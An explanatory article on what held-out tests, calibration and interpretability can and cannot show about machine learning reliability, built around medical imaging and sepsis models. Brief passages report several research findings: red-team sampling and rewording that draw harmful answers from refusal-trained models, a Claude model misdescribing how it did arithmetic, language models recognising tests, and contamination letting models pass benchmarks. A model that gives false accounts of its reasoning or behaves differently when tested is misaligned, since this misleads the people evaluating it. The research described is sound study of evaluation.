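# What held-out testing, calibration and interpretability show about the reliability of machine learning outputs

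## Reliable models and correct outputs

A machine learning model is a computer program that turns an input into an output using a rule that a computer derived from examples, rather than one that a programmer wrote. The input may be an email, an X-ray image or a question, and the output a verdict such as "spam", a diagnosis or a few sentences of text. For many tasks, people can attach the right answer, called a label, to each example. A radiologist, for instance, may label an X-ray image "pneumonia" or "healthy".

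Training produces the rule. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of varying strength. An X-ray enters the network as a long list of brightness values. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of the connections, known as weights, adds up the results and passes a number that depends on the sum to the next layer. The last layer produces a number between 0 and 1, and the output is "pneumonia" if that number is above a cut-off. At the start, the weights are arbitrary and the outputs are worthless. A training algorithm then compares outputs with labels, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over thousands or millions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, the early layers of an image network may come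 to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to combinations of these, such as faces. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are trained in a similar way on text.

Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. This makes models opaque, meaning that people cannot follow or assess how a model reached its output. A model can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret. A developer can print every weight and every activation (the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer), but the printout does not explain the output. Large general-purpose models have billions or trillions of weights and spread information over many units at once, so researchers often cannot isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour. Developers have the same difficulty with their own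 models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that the company's Claude models acquire in training as "inscrutable to us".

### A model that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a hospital has a model that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. Such models exist. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes pneumonia models trained and tested on 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. In our example, whose numbers are invented, the hospital runs a held-out test of its model on 1,000 labelled images that nobody used to train or choose it. Of these images, 100 show pneumonia. The model classifies 950 of the 1,000 correctly.

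That figure is evidence of the model's reliability, meaning how often its outputs are correct over a stated population of inputs. Correctness is a property of one output. If the model outputs "healthy" for a particular patient, the patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, and the output is wrong or right accordingly. It is never 95% right. (Usage varies. Some researchers also speak of the reliability of a single prediction.)

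A reliability figure always applies to a particular population, which statisticians describe by its distribution, meaning which inputs and right answers occur in it and how often. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, define a model's accuracy as the probability that it gives the right label for a case drawn at random from a distribution. The hospital's test distribution has nine healthy patients for every one with pneumonia, so a rule that ignores the image and always outputs "healthy" would be right on 900 of the 1,000 cases without finding a single case of pneumonia. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, similarly observes that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely reports it will nearly always be right, even if its outputs have little or no connection to who is ill. On a ward where 40% of patients have pneumonia, the reliability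 of the same "always healthy" rule would fall from 90% to 60%.

The model gets 950 images right, 50 more than a method that doesn't read the images. Very different sets of 50 errors would give the same total. Here are three such sets.

| Pneumonias missed | False alarms | Right when the output is "pneumonia" | Right when the output is "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 of 50 | 900 of 950 |
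| 25 | 25 | 75 of 100 | 875 of 900 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 of 150 | 850 of 850 |

All three rows describe a model with a 95% record, but they differ for a doctor who has just received the output "pneumonia". The share of those outputs that were wrong in the test ranges from zero to one in three. The models also differ in harm, since a missed pneumonia and an unnecessary course of antibiotics are not equally bad. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows how unequal such harms can be, using a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend a cut-off of only 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every malignant tumour that gets one.

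Suppose the hospital knows it is in the middle row. Then 25 of the 900 "healthy" outputs are wrong, and the table doesn't show which. In *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) object on these grounds to justifying trust in an output by the model's overall test score, because that score can be excellent while particular predictions are unreliable.

The hospital could check whether errors are concentrated in certain kinds of image, as they are in real models. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model for detecting pneumothorax, a condition in which air in the chest collapses a lung. The model gave each image a score, and they measured its performance by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which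 is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model's overall AUROC was 0.87, but when a radiologist sorted the pneumothorax images by whether a chest drain was visible, it was 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. A drain is the usual treatment, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test contained one. The overall figure therefore came largely from patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated, and the model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives were at risk.

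A radiologist found the split by looking through the model's errors and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. A clustering program that had no labels for drains, and grouped the pneumothorax images by the model's activations, also found much of the split. In a group with few errors, 84% of the images showed a drain, compared with 17% in a group with many errors. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped X-rays without medical information, using only the balance of coarse and fine detail in each image. They trained models for three lung findings and compared AUROC across the groups. AUROC varied more across these groups than across random groups of the same size and with the same share of diseased patients, in some comparisons nearly twice as much. Errors can therefore follow image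 features that a doctor would have no reason to record.

Finer groups help, but each still gives the hospital a frequency for a group rather than for the individual patient. A patient belongs to many groups at once (images with a drain, images from an old scanner, outputs of "healthy"), and their frequencies will differ. Which one to use depends on what the doctor knows about the patient and on whether anyone has labelled enough similar cases.

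### What each kind of evidence observes

A held-out test compares a model's outputs with the labels on a set of cases and counts the matches. The count doesn't depend on how the model arrived at each output, so the method works as well on an opaque model as on a transparent one. It estimates the model's reliability on the distribution that supplied the test cases. It can't be run on a new patient, because the patient's label is still unknown and the model is being used to predict it.

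Another line of evidence comes from comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy. Many models can give each output a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that is meant to be the probability that the output is correct. Once the right answers are known, researchers can check whether outputs with a score of 0.8 were right about 80% of the time. A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often its outputs are correct.

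A model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use to a doctor with a single patient. Suppose the pneumonia model, which is right 95% of the time, attaches a confidence of 0.95 to every one of its 1,000 outputs. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but they are of no use for finding the 50 errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use a similar example, with a constant confidence of 0.6, to distinguish knowing the average error rate from knowing which answers are wrong. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every item.

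The constant score lacks discrimination, which is how well a score separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. AUROC can measure this too. In medicine it usually compares patients who have a disease with patients who don't, as in the pneumothorax figures. Applied to confidence, as in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. For the pneumonia model there are 950 times 50, or 47,500, such pairs. A constant score ties on all of them, and since a tie counts as half, the AUROC is 0.5. At 0.8, roughly one pair in five is in the wrong order. At 1.0, all 50 errors would have lower scores than every correct output, and the hospital could pick a cut-off and send everything below it to a radiologist. Of all the statistics about a model's outputs,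 discrimination comes closest to showing which 5% are wrong. But because it is still a statistic, a doctor with one output and one score has to assume that the score behaves for this patient as it did in the test.

The remaining kind of evidence comes from interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally and why it gives its outputs. Researchers read a model's activations and also change them to see how the output changes. When Anthropic's researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, they found activity that represented Texas on the way to the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The experiment shows that the model was using the intermediate step, which counting right answers could not have shown. Barez and colleagues stress that two models can give identical outputs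 on every test case but compute them in radically different ways, with only one relying on features that will hold up elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that interpretability tools rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

### Explaining an answer and supporting it

Evidence of how a model produced an output can be mistaken for evidence that the output is correct. Suppose the pneumonia model outputs "pneumonia", and a heat map, which marks the pixels that most influenced the output, highlights a hazy white patch at the base of the right lung. A radiologist would look there too. But fluid from heart failure or a partly collapsed lung can look much the same, so the heat map may accurately show what influenced the output even if the patient does not have pneumonia.

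An explanation in this sense is an account of what produced the output, while support is a reason to think the output is true. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) similarly distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives grounds for thinking a decision is good but need not describe how it was made. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), a critique of research on explainable AI, criticizes researchers for blurring the two by picking images in which the model appears to rely on the same parts of an object as a person would, and inviting the viewer to conclude that the model deserves trust.

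An output can be well supported without an accurate explanation of how the model produced it, and vice versa. Anthropic found that when a Claude model adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That description is false, but the answer is correct, and anyone can confirm it by doing the sum on paper. This check is about as strong as support gets, and it requires no knowledge of the model.

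Conversely, a false answer can have a good explanation. The same researchers traced how a Claude model declines questions about people it has no information on. A circuit that is on by default leads to a refusal, and activity that marks a name as familiar switches the circuit off. When a name is familiar but the model has nothing else stored about the person, the circuit can still switch off, and the model produces a hallucination, a plausible but false statement. People can then explain in some detail why the model answered, but the explanation is, if anything, a reason to disbelieve the answer.

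An explanation can still support an output if sensible explanations accompany correct outputs more often than wrong ones. In *PulmoX-Net*, which presents a chest X-ray model of that name, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps, all from correct outputs. The highlighted area lay wholly or partly on the lungs and chest in 93% of the maps, and visibly reflected some artefact of the image in 9%, so a correct output can come with a doubtful reason. But because the review included no maps from wrong outputs, it can't show whether a sensible map is a sign of a correct output.

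For the pneumonia model, a map on the lungs is evidence that an output is right only if such maps are more common for correct outputs than for wrong ones. Before anyone sees a map, the odds that an output is right are 950 to 50, or 19 to 1. If 93% of maps fall on the lungs for correct and wrong outputs alike, a map on the lungs leaves the odds at 19 to 1. If the share is 93% for correct outputs but only 31% for wrong ones, the same map triples the odds to 57 to 1, and the chance of an error drops from 5% to under 2%.

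## What a held-out test establishes

Training fits a model's weights to the labels on the training images, so a high score on those images shows only that the fitting worked. A model can get that score without learning anything about pneumonia, as a student can pass an exam by memorising the answer sheet. Grote and colleagues give the extreme case of a deep neural network trained on white noise, which contains nothing to learn. The network fits the training sample closely but fails on new samples.

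A fresh random sample doesn't have this problem. Suppose the finished pneumonia model gives the right output for a proportion p of all the X-rays in the hospital's population. If the hospital draws 1,000 of them at random, the share the model gets right will vary from sample to sample, but its average over all possible samples is exactly p. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. This argument requires the model to be independent of the test images. The training images don't meet that condition, because the training algorithm selected this model, out of all those it could have produced, for doing well on them.

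The hospital can't train the model on the images it holds back, so a larger test set may make the model slightly worse, though it also gives a better estimate of the model's performance.

### The margin of error

A single sample can still mislead, because it may happen to contain unusually easy images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often that happens. If p is the model's true reliability and p̂ is its score on n independently drawn test images, then for any margin t

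P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

The left side is the probability that the score misses the true reliability by t or more. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the 95% margin, t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 1,000 images the margin is 4.3 points, so the hospital's score of 95% has a range of 90.7% to 99.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, and reducing it to one point takes about 18,400. The formula doesn't include the size of the population or the number of weights in the model.

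The margin is this wide because the inequality has to hold for every possible reliability, including 50%, where scores vary most from sample to sample. Scores vary less for a model that is right about 95% of the time, and the exact binomial interval takes this into account. It contains every value of p for which a score of 950 or more and a score of 950 or less each have a probability of at least 2.5%. For the hospital, the interval runs from 93.5% to 96.3%.

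Many evaluations of language models use a quicker method, based on the bell curve, to calculate margins of error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that these margins are too narrow on small tests. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, the interval shrinks to zero width, even though the model's true accuracy is still uncertain.

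All these calculations assume independent test cases. Suppose the 1,000 images came from 250 patients, four from each, and the model was always either right on all four of a patient's images or wrong on all four. The hospital would then have only 250 independent results, and the Hoeffding margin would double to 8.6 points. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem in reading tests with several questions about one passage.

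The margin is also wider for smaller groups. Only 100 of the hospital's images show pneumonia. If the model finds 75 of them, the exact interval for the share it finds runs from 65% to 83%. That range is 18 points wide, even though the same test measures overall reliability to within three points.

The 95% describes the method rather than any one result. As Grote and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds only before anyone draws the sample. If many hospitals ran such tests, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true figure, but a hospital whose interval missed it would have no sign of the error.

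### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Some failures matter even at rates far below 5%. If a model fails on a fraction f of cases, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n (more exactly, ln 20 divided by n). A thousand trials without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would fail 3,000 times a day. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is one failure, and someone has to judge every output.

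Researchers have looked for ways to estimate such rates from fewer samples. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question well many times and badly on occasion. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

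They alter the model's activations so that it misbehaves more often, then sample replies from the altered version. To correct for this, they weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the altered version are harmful, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The original's estimated failure rate is then 100/500 divided by 2,000, or one in 10,000. In their tests, the method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for estimating hallucination rates.

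The estimate requires access to the model's weights and uses a second language model to judge the replies, which it can get wrong. The estimate also applies to only one exact wording, so a tiny failure rate on the tested questions may be a poor guide to the failure rate on the questions people go on to ask. For one request, the chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was just under one in a million, but for the worst of 25 rewordings with much the same meaning, it was 19%.

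Other methods distribute samples differently. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but use the model's activations to keep shifting samples towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and splits the rare event into a chain of more likely steps. For example, a chain of nine steps, each with a one in ten chance, has a probability of one in a billion.

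Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of test questions to a much larger one. They estimate the probability of a bad reply to each test question and measure how the highest probability grows as the number of questions increases. On a suitable scale the growth is close to a straight line, so they fit a line to the ten riskiest questions and extend it. From 900 questions they forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts assume that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions in use, and depend heavily on which ten happen to be the riskiest.

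The 3/n rule requires only independent trials and a way to recognise a failure. These methods need fewer samples because they also make assumptions about unsampled cases. Jones and colleagues could check their line at 90,000 questions, but a developer who extends it to a billion has to assume it stays straight.

### Using one test many times

The arithmetic so far holds only if nobody used the test to choose the model. Suppose the hospital tries 20 candidate models on its 1,000 images and keeps the one with the highest score. If every candidate's true accuracy is 95% and their errors are independent, the winner will score about 96.2% on average. The extra 1.2 points are due to luck, so the winner's expected accuracy on new patients is still 95%.

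Hoeffding's inequality can allow for this if the hospital fixes all 20 candidates before it looks at any scores. The 2 in the formula becomes 40, and the margin grows from 4.3 to 5.8 points. For 1,000 candidates, it is still only 7.3 points. This simple correction no longer works once developers look at the scores, adjust a model and test again, because each new model then depends on the test images. Grote and colleagues conclude that, strictly, a developer can use a test set only once. Scorzato (2024) goes further in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, arguing that researchers who read an article that used a dataset and then design a new model shouldn't test it on that dataset. He concedes that this is hard to follow in practice.

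The same effect can distort public rankings. Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers, let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulates this practice and finds that picking the best of 20 versions adds about 50 points to a model's rating.

The best-known attempt to measure how much damage test-set reuse has done in practice is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019). They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had been comparing image models for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model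 fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

The drops were too large to be due to chance, since the new ImageNet test had 10,000 images and a margin of error of at most one point. The pattern of results also doesn't fit reuse of the old tests as the cause. If developers had been fitting their models to the old test images, later models, which came after more rounds of tuning, should have gained more on the old test than on the new one. Instead, each point of improvement on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

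Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They had asked paid workers which photographs showed a given object, and built several ImageNet test sets according to how often workers picked each image. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test for the images workers picked most often, and 11.8 points lower for images chosen to match how often workers picked the original test's images. Both sets had correct labels and came from the same website. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a statistical bias in the matching. Correcting for it left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

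This doesn't rule out harm from reuse. Recht and colleagues note that reuse could have harmed every model about equally, which would leave the ranking intact. But *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* also found little sign of serious harm in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Entrants could check their models repeatedly against one test set, and a second set, used once, decided the final ranking. On this evidence, reuse has done less harm than the theory allows, at least where people tune broadly similar models. Small choices about which images to include changed ImageNet accuracy by 14 points.

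### Test items in the training data

Leakage is a more serious problem for language models, whose training data include much of the public internet. If a test's questions and answers are online, a model may have trained on them, in which case the test is no longer held out.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data of four base models. Base models are language models that have been trained to continue text but not trained further as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep generating text after it had answered. Some of the models reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the answers, although none of these were in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test,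 including the misspelling "examble" in one of them, and 80% of GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average score over 20 tests, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. The adjusted score may understate a model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the leaked items unaided. The absence of a match also doesn't show that the training data were clean, because a model can benefit from an item without reciting it.

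To measure how much a leak raises test scores, researchers have to control what a model trains on. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, wrote 2,048 groups of programming tasks, each with four possible answers, in which the right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out from the task. He then trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same tasks. Without the facts, the models scored about 25%, the same as guessing. With them, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task. Most of the gain remained when he reworded the tasks, so rewording a leaked test doesn't fix it.

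The size of the effect varies with the amount of exposure. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes small language models trained from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more. The largest had only 344 million weights, so these results can't be used to correct a current model's score.

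More test items won't fix a leak. Hoeffding's margin shrinks as n grows, but it shrinks around the wrong number.

### Wrong answer keys

Test labels can be wrong. Suppose radiologists mislabelled 30 of the hospital's 1,000 images. On those images, a correct output counts as an error and an incorrect one counts as correct. If all 30 are among the model's 50 apparent errors, the model made only 20 errors. If none are, it made 80. The true score on these images could be anywhere from 92% to 98%, and testing on more images with the same rate of mislabelling wouldn't narrow that range.

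In language model tests, the answer key is often a program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a popular set of 500 programming problems. Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some checks required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected solutions that worked. Because OpenAI chose problems that a model had failed, the percentage can't be applied to the other 362, but the problems found to be flawed make up at least 16% of the whole set.

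The flaws can also reveal leakage. The company's GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. The checks for one problem required a parameter that the description left out, yet the model's written reasoning included that parameter and the software version that introduced it. Passing such a problem is better evidence of exposure to the answer than of programming skill.

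As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors can turn out to be errors in the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, got 49 right. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists who had written those problems, the specialists found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with the model. No model solved the one remaining problem, whose solution involves what the researchers call "some play on the terms in the prompt".

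Rechecking only the disagreements can raise a model's score but never lower it, because an answer that matches an error in the answer key goes unnoticed. Such matches are unlikely in this test, because the answers are numbers that nobody could guess and the model would have to make the same mistake as the specialist. They are much more likely with chest X-rays, where there are only two possible outputs and a model trained on radiologists' labels may have learned the radiologists' mistakes.

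For a score of 49 out of 50, the exact binomial interval runs from 89% to 99.9%. That interval is valid only if the problems are a random sample of some population, but these came from specialists whom the organisers knew and invited. Chandra and colleagues also ran each model only once, and a second run could give different answers.

### What the hospital can conclude

Suppose the hospital avoids these problems by drawing its 1,000 images at random from its own patients, keeping them out of training, using them once and labeling them accurately. It can then state that the model is right on between 93.5% and 96.3% of such images. The method used to calculate this range misses the true figure at most one time in 20. The statement holds as long as the patients and the equipment stay the same.

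The test result would also hold if the model were wrong about every patient in a group that makes up 4% of the population, since that group would account for only about 40 of the 50 errors. The test bounds the average error rate across the hospital's patients, but the output for any one of them may still be wrong.

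## Why test accuracy may not carry over to new conditions

Suppose the hospital starts using its model in an intensive care unit where 40% of patients have pneumonia, rather than the 10% in the test. In the test, the model found 75 of the 100 pneumonias and gave the right output for 875 of the 900 healthy patients (the middle row of the earlier table). If it does equally well on each group in the new unit, then out of 1,000 patients it will be right about 300 of the 400 who have pneumonia and 583 of the 600 who don't. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 88%, and the share of "healthy" outputs that are wrong rises from 3% to 15%, even though the model hasn't changed.

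A distribution shift is a difference between the population a model was tested on and the population it is used on. Grote and colleagues note that statistical learning theory gives no guarantee under such a shift. A distribution has two parts: how often each input x occurs, P(x), and how likely each answer y is for a given input, P(y|x). A new scanner changes P(x) because its images differ from those in the test. A new disease that leaves the same white patches on the lungs as pneumonia changes P(y|x) because the same image is now less likely to mean pneumonia. Testing on more images from the original population would not reveal either change.

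### Where shifts come from

Natural shifts result from changes in background conditions, such as the arrival of COVID-19. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a model that the software company Epic Systems supplies to hospitals to warn of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the model raised alerts on 9% of patients per day. Three weeks after, it raised them on 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many. The study didn't measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The pandemic also changed P(y|x). Grote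 and colleagues mention that the virus mutated and many of its initial symptoms lost their predictive value.

Using a model can also cause a shift. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. If the bank charges a higher interest rate to people with a high predicted risk, the extra cost makes them more likely to default. In medicine, a prediction can instead make the outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that the purpose of predicting an illness is often to prevent it. If doctors act on a warning and the patient stays well, the records show a false alarm.

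Researchers write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with weights θ. A test on data collected before deployment can't sample D(θ), because that distribution doesn't exist yet. Developers usually respond by retraining the model on newer data, but deploying the retrained model changes the population again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the search for ways to train models that work well on the distributions their own deployment produces.

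A model can also fail in new conditions because it learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but not in other conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors draw around lesions they judge to be cancerous. The marks reflect the doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that isn't in the photograph, so a model that uses them can score higher on held-out photographs than one that uses only the skin. But a clinic would use the model to help doctors make that judgement, before they have drawn any marks.

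Recent language models often classify their input as a likely test, so their behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the study of 158,323 chest X-rays mentioned earlier, shows how much a shortcut can add to a test score. The images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers trained a model on images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out patients from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

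The pooled AUROC of 0.931 was misleading even for the two original hospitals. When the researchers tested the model on each hospital's patients separately, AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The pooled figure was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. At these rates, nearly three-quarters of the pairs match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it, and a model can rank all of those correctly just by identifying the hospital. Ranking patients only by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

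A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

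This shows that the shortcut was available, but not that the pneumonia model used it. To find out, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals and trained a new model on each group.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
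|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the disease, the better the model did on the held-out test and the worse it did in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance, so that most cases came from NIH, had the same effect. A developer choosing by held-out scores alone would have picked the model that did worst in Indiana.

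The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. The 95% interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The labels also differed, since the program that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. The drop in performance at new hospitals was statistically significant in three of five comparisons.

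The share of "pneumonia" outputs that were correct, which a doctor needs to know to interpret them, changed more than the AUROC did. With the cut-off set to catch at least 95% of pneumonias, 28% of these outputs were correct on the pooled test, compared with 1.3% in Indiana, where pneumonia was about a tenth as common.

Training a separate model for each hospital doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient images from emergency department images every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients.

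### Equal scores, different models

In Zech and colleagues' experiment, using the shortcut helped the model fit the training data. A model can also fail in new conditions when a bad solution fits the training data no better than a good one. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on a held-out test.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" uses a simple model of an epidemic to show how versions of a model that do equally well on held-out data can make very different predictions about new conditions. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit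 the early case counts, and both would pass a test on counts held back from the same weeks. But 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version, and less than 5% in the second. More data from the early weeks would hardly help to choose between them.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training ResNet-50, a standard image model, 50 times on the ImageNet photographs. The training runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On the ordinary test, the 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

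The wider spread of scores on the pixelated images is the evidence of underspecification, because it shows that the models had learned different things that made no difference on the ordinary test. The fall in the average could simply mean that pixelated images are harder. A model's score on the ordinary test was also a poor predictor of its score on the altered images. A larger network, trained on far more photographs, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, still about nine times that on the ordinary test.

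In the paper's medical example, ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Two of the copies had confidence scores that matched the frequency of disease about equally well on each familiar type of camera, but their calibration clearly differed on the new type.

If the pneumonia model's developer had trained it twice with different random seeds, both versions might have scored 95%, but one might do much worse in the intensive care unit, and the held-out test can't show which. D'Amour and colleagues recommend "stress tests" for the conditions in which people will use the model, such as new cameras or different groups of patients. Those tests can only cover conditions that someone has thought of. Researchers can also look inside the models. In an experiment on matching parentheses,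 they used the models' internals to distinguish between models that were equally accurate.

### Testing a sepsis model where hospitals use it

The most direct way to find out how a model performs in a new place is to test it on labelled cases from there. Researchers call this external validation. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

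The two figures partly measure different tasks, which helps explain the gap, along with differences in patients. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Their figure is therefore closer to measuring what a hospital wants from a warning system.

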